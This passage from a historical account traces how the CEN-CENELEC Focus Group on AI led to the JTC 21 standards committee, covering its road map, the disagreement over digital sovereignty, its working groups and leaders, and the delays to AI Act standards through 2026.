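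In June 2020 the group answered with 34 recommendations under 12 themes. This was the clearest case of the group acting as the interface with the Commission. The Commission did not propose its AI law until April 2021, so officials had ten months to use the advice.

It's much harder to tell whether they did. The Commission eventually asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, which CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) lists. They include risk management, cybersecurity, quality management, conformity assessment and every requirement mentioned above. But the Commission had put those requirements in the White Paper before the group commented on them, so the overlap isn't evidence of the group's influence.

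The response had a more visible effect within the standards organisations. CEN and CENELEC announced JTC 21 the following year and said they had based the new committee partly on the response's recommendations.

### The road map

The group delivered its road map to the Technical Boards in September 2020. The road map named 13 themes but addressed only seven, leaving six for others, so the boards still lacked a full account of what Europe needed. Setting priorities was part of the group's job, and this was a reasonable way for volunteers with a deadline to do it.

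In February 2021, five months after the road map, Bezombes listed technical problems that standards writers still faced. Explainability, the ability to give reasons for a system's output, needed more research. Nobody had settled how to specify or assess fairness, and he noted that regional differences might matter. Certifying a safety-critical system that operates in an open environment, such as a public road, might depend on simulation. In that case, someone would first have to certify the simulated copy of the system and the model of its surroundings. He wanted preparatory work on such questions to start early, before anyone tried to write a standard.

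He also warned that AI standardisation was fragmented, with a trend towards "proliferation and overlapping". At the end of 2018 Ziegler had found little overlap between the organisations. If both were right, overlap had increased while the Focus Group was at work. That strengthened the case for a body to keep track of AI standards work, but also the objection that Europe should not add another source of AI standards.

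### The disagreement over digital sovereignty

The members could not reach consensus on digital sovereignty. The term broadly means Europe's ability to control the technology, data and infrastructure it depends on, though people use it for anything from data protection to favouring European suppliers.

Sovereignty is an especially awkward subject for CEN and CENELEC. Their members include countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland and Turkey, and the United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, while the group was at work. These countries have to publish the same European standards but have no vote on EU policy. Sovereignty is also hard to reconcile with the priority for international work. A separate European standard is easy to defend if the international text conflicts with European law, but harder if that text works and the objection is that Europe did not control it.

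Bezombes still treated the question as open in February 2021. He suggested that sovereignty might lead to new sets of standards on digital identity, ownership, law enforcement, jurisdiction and territory, but said standards experts needed to understand the concept better before they could anticipate what it would require. He wanted them to deal with it at European level "to avoid national bias".

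CEN and CENELEC were less cautious in public. On 21 April 2021, the day the Commission presented its AI law, they welcomed the opportunities the law brought for "ensuring the digital sovereignty of Europe" (*European Standards support the EU ambitions on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), although their own experts had not agreed on what digital sovereignty meant for standards.

### From the road map to a permanent committee

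The group ended the road map with three recommendations. The most consequential was to create a permanent joint committee on AI, modelled on JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity and data protection. JTC 13 adopts international standards where they suit Europe and otherwise writes its own. This model offered a practical answer to the old argument about duplication, because such a committee can have a full programme without competing with SC 42.

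The group also recommended a contact point with the European Commission. Several EU officials now fill a similar role by attending JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they check that the work fits the aims of the AI Act but do not draft the standards.

On 8 February 2021 Bezombes described the Focus Group as "transitioning towards" a joint committee for "AI and data". CEN and CENELEC announced the committee in early March, with Denmark's DS as its secretariat. They had dropped data from the name but kept standards for "AI and related data" in the scope. The committee was to begin by identifying and adopting existing or forthcoming international standards. It would also produce documents to meet European needs and support EU law.

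Sources disagree about when JTC 21 began. In March and April 2021 CEN and CENELEC wrote that they had already established it, but CEN-CENELEC's current web page on AI gives 1 June 2021 as the date of establishment. The European Commission's Rolling Plan resolves most of the disagreement by giving 1 June as the day the committee started its activities. The Technical Boards therefore probably created JTC 21 by early March, and it began work three months later. There was the same confusion over the Focus Group's founding, between the decision to create it and its first day of work. When the Commission proposed the AI law in April, the committee that would write standards for it existed but had not started work.

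CEN and CENELEC also gave two accounts of where the idea came from. In March they credited the White Paper response and the German standardisation road map for AI, and did not mention the Focus Group's road map. In April they credited the White Paper response and the Focus Group's road map.

The German document was a separate project. DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* recounts that about 300 experts contributed to it and that its organisers presented it to the federal government on 30 November 2020. It came out two months after the Focus Group's road map, so it could have influenced the boards' decision but not the group's recommendation. The March announcement may also have cited the wrong document, because the two had similar names. Either way, in its business plan of March 2022, CEN-CENELEC named the Focus Group's road map as a basis for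 JTC 21's objectives, first working groups and choice of standards.

### Working groups and leaders

The Focus Group had proposed an advisory group to support the chair of the new committee, and JTC 21 created one as Working Group 1. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), a presentation by two consultants at DS, uses the road map's name for it, "Chair Advisory Group". CEN-CENELEC call it the Strategic Advisory Group. It explores how European standards and technical reports can support a trustworthy digital single market, according to StandICT.eu's *CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence WG1 Strategic Advisory Group*. The Focus Group did similar work, so part of its role continued within the committee that replaced it.

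The other working groups took longer to settle. In March 2022, nine months after it started, JTC 21 still described its first working groups as a plan. Its framework had three blocks, for foundational standards, engineering and conformity assessment, under a common heading of ethical and societal aspects. JTC 21 deliberately left the groups' titles and scopes open. The table compares the framework with the groups that existed in May 2024.

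| Working group | Convenors, May 2024 | Closest part of the 2022 framework |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1, advisory group | Patrick Bezombes, Francisco Medeiros | None |
| WG 2, operational aspects | Emilia Tantar, Ansgar Koene | Conformity assessment, including monitoring in use |
| WG 3, engineering aspects | James Davenport, Anders Kofod-Petersen | Engineering |
| WG 4, foundational and societal aspects | Laurence Devillers | Foundational standards, ethical and societal aspects |
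| WG 5, cybersecurity | None listed | Security, one item under engineering |

Cybersecurity's place in the work changed most. In early 2021 Bezombes was still unsure whether it belonged in the committee's scope. The Commission then made it one of the ten subjects of its request, and by February 2024 JTC 21 had a separate working group for it. Ethics became less prominent. It stood above all the technical work in the framework, but in practice it shares a working group with terminology and other basic concepts.

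Bezombes is the clearest personal link between the Focus Group and JTC 21. He became vice-chair of JTC 21 and convenor of its advisory group, and was vice-chair by the time *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation* (Bezombes, 2022) appeared. Tantar, whose small Luxembourg firm had joined the Focus Group in 2020, became co-convenor of the group on operational aspects. An expert from a small company could therefore reach a leading position, although one case is little evidence about small firms in general.

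Sebastian Hallensleben, who headed digitalisation and AI at VDE, became chair, according to the OECD's *Sebastian Hallensleben*. VDE runs DKE, the Focus Group's German co-leader, so the top two posts stayed with the same two countries. Hallensleben may have been the German co-convenor whom Bezombes did not name, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Denmark gained most from the change. DS provided the secretary of JTC 21, Kim Skov Hilding, and by 2024 it held the secretariats of three working groups. These posts gave DS no extra vote, but they left it well placed to follow all of the committee's work.

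JTC 21 also kept to the division of work that the Focus Group had favoured. Early on, it adopted two SC 42 standards, EN ISO/IEC 22989 on AI concepts and terminology and EN ISO/IEC 23053 on systems that use machine learning. They were the two projects already on SC 42's programme at its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and they became European standards in 2023. JTC 21 decided to write its own standards for trustworthiness, risk management and data quality, where the AI Act sets specific requirements.

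### JTC 21 in late 2026

JTC 21 now has over 300 experts, but its standards for the AI Act are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In October 2025 the Technical Boards took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It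 gained legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development that month. By then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended the AI Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were missing. The dispute over openness also continues. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).
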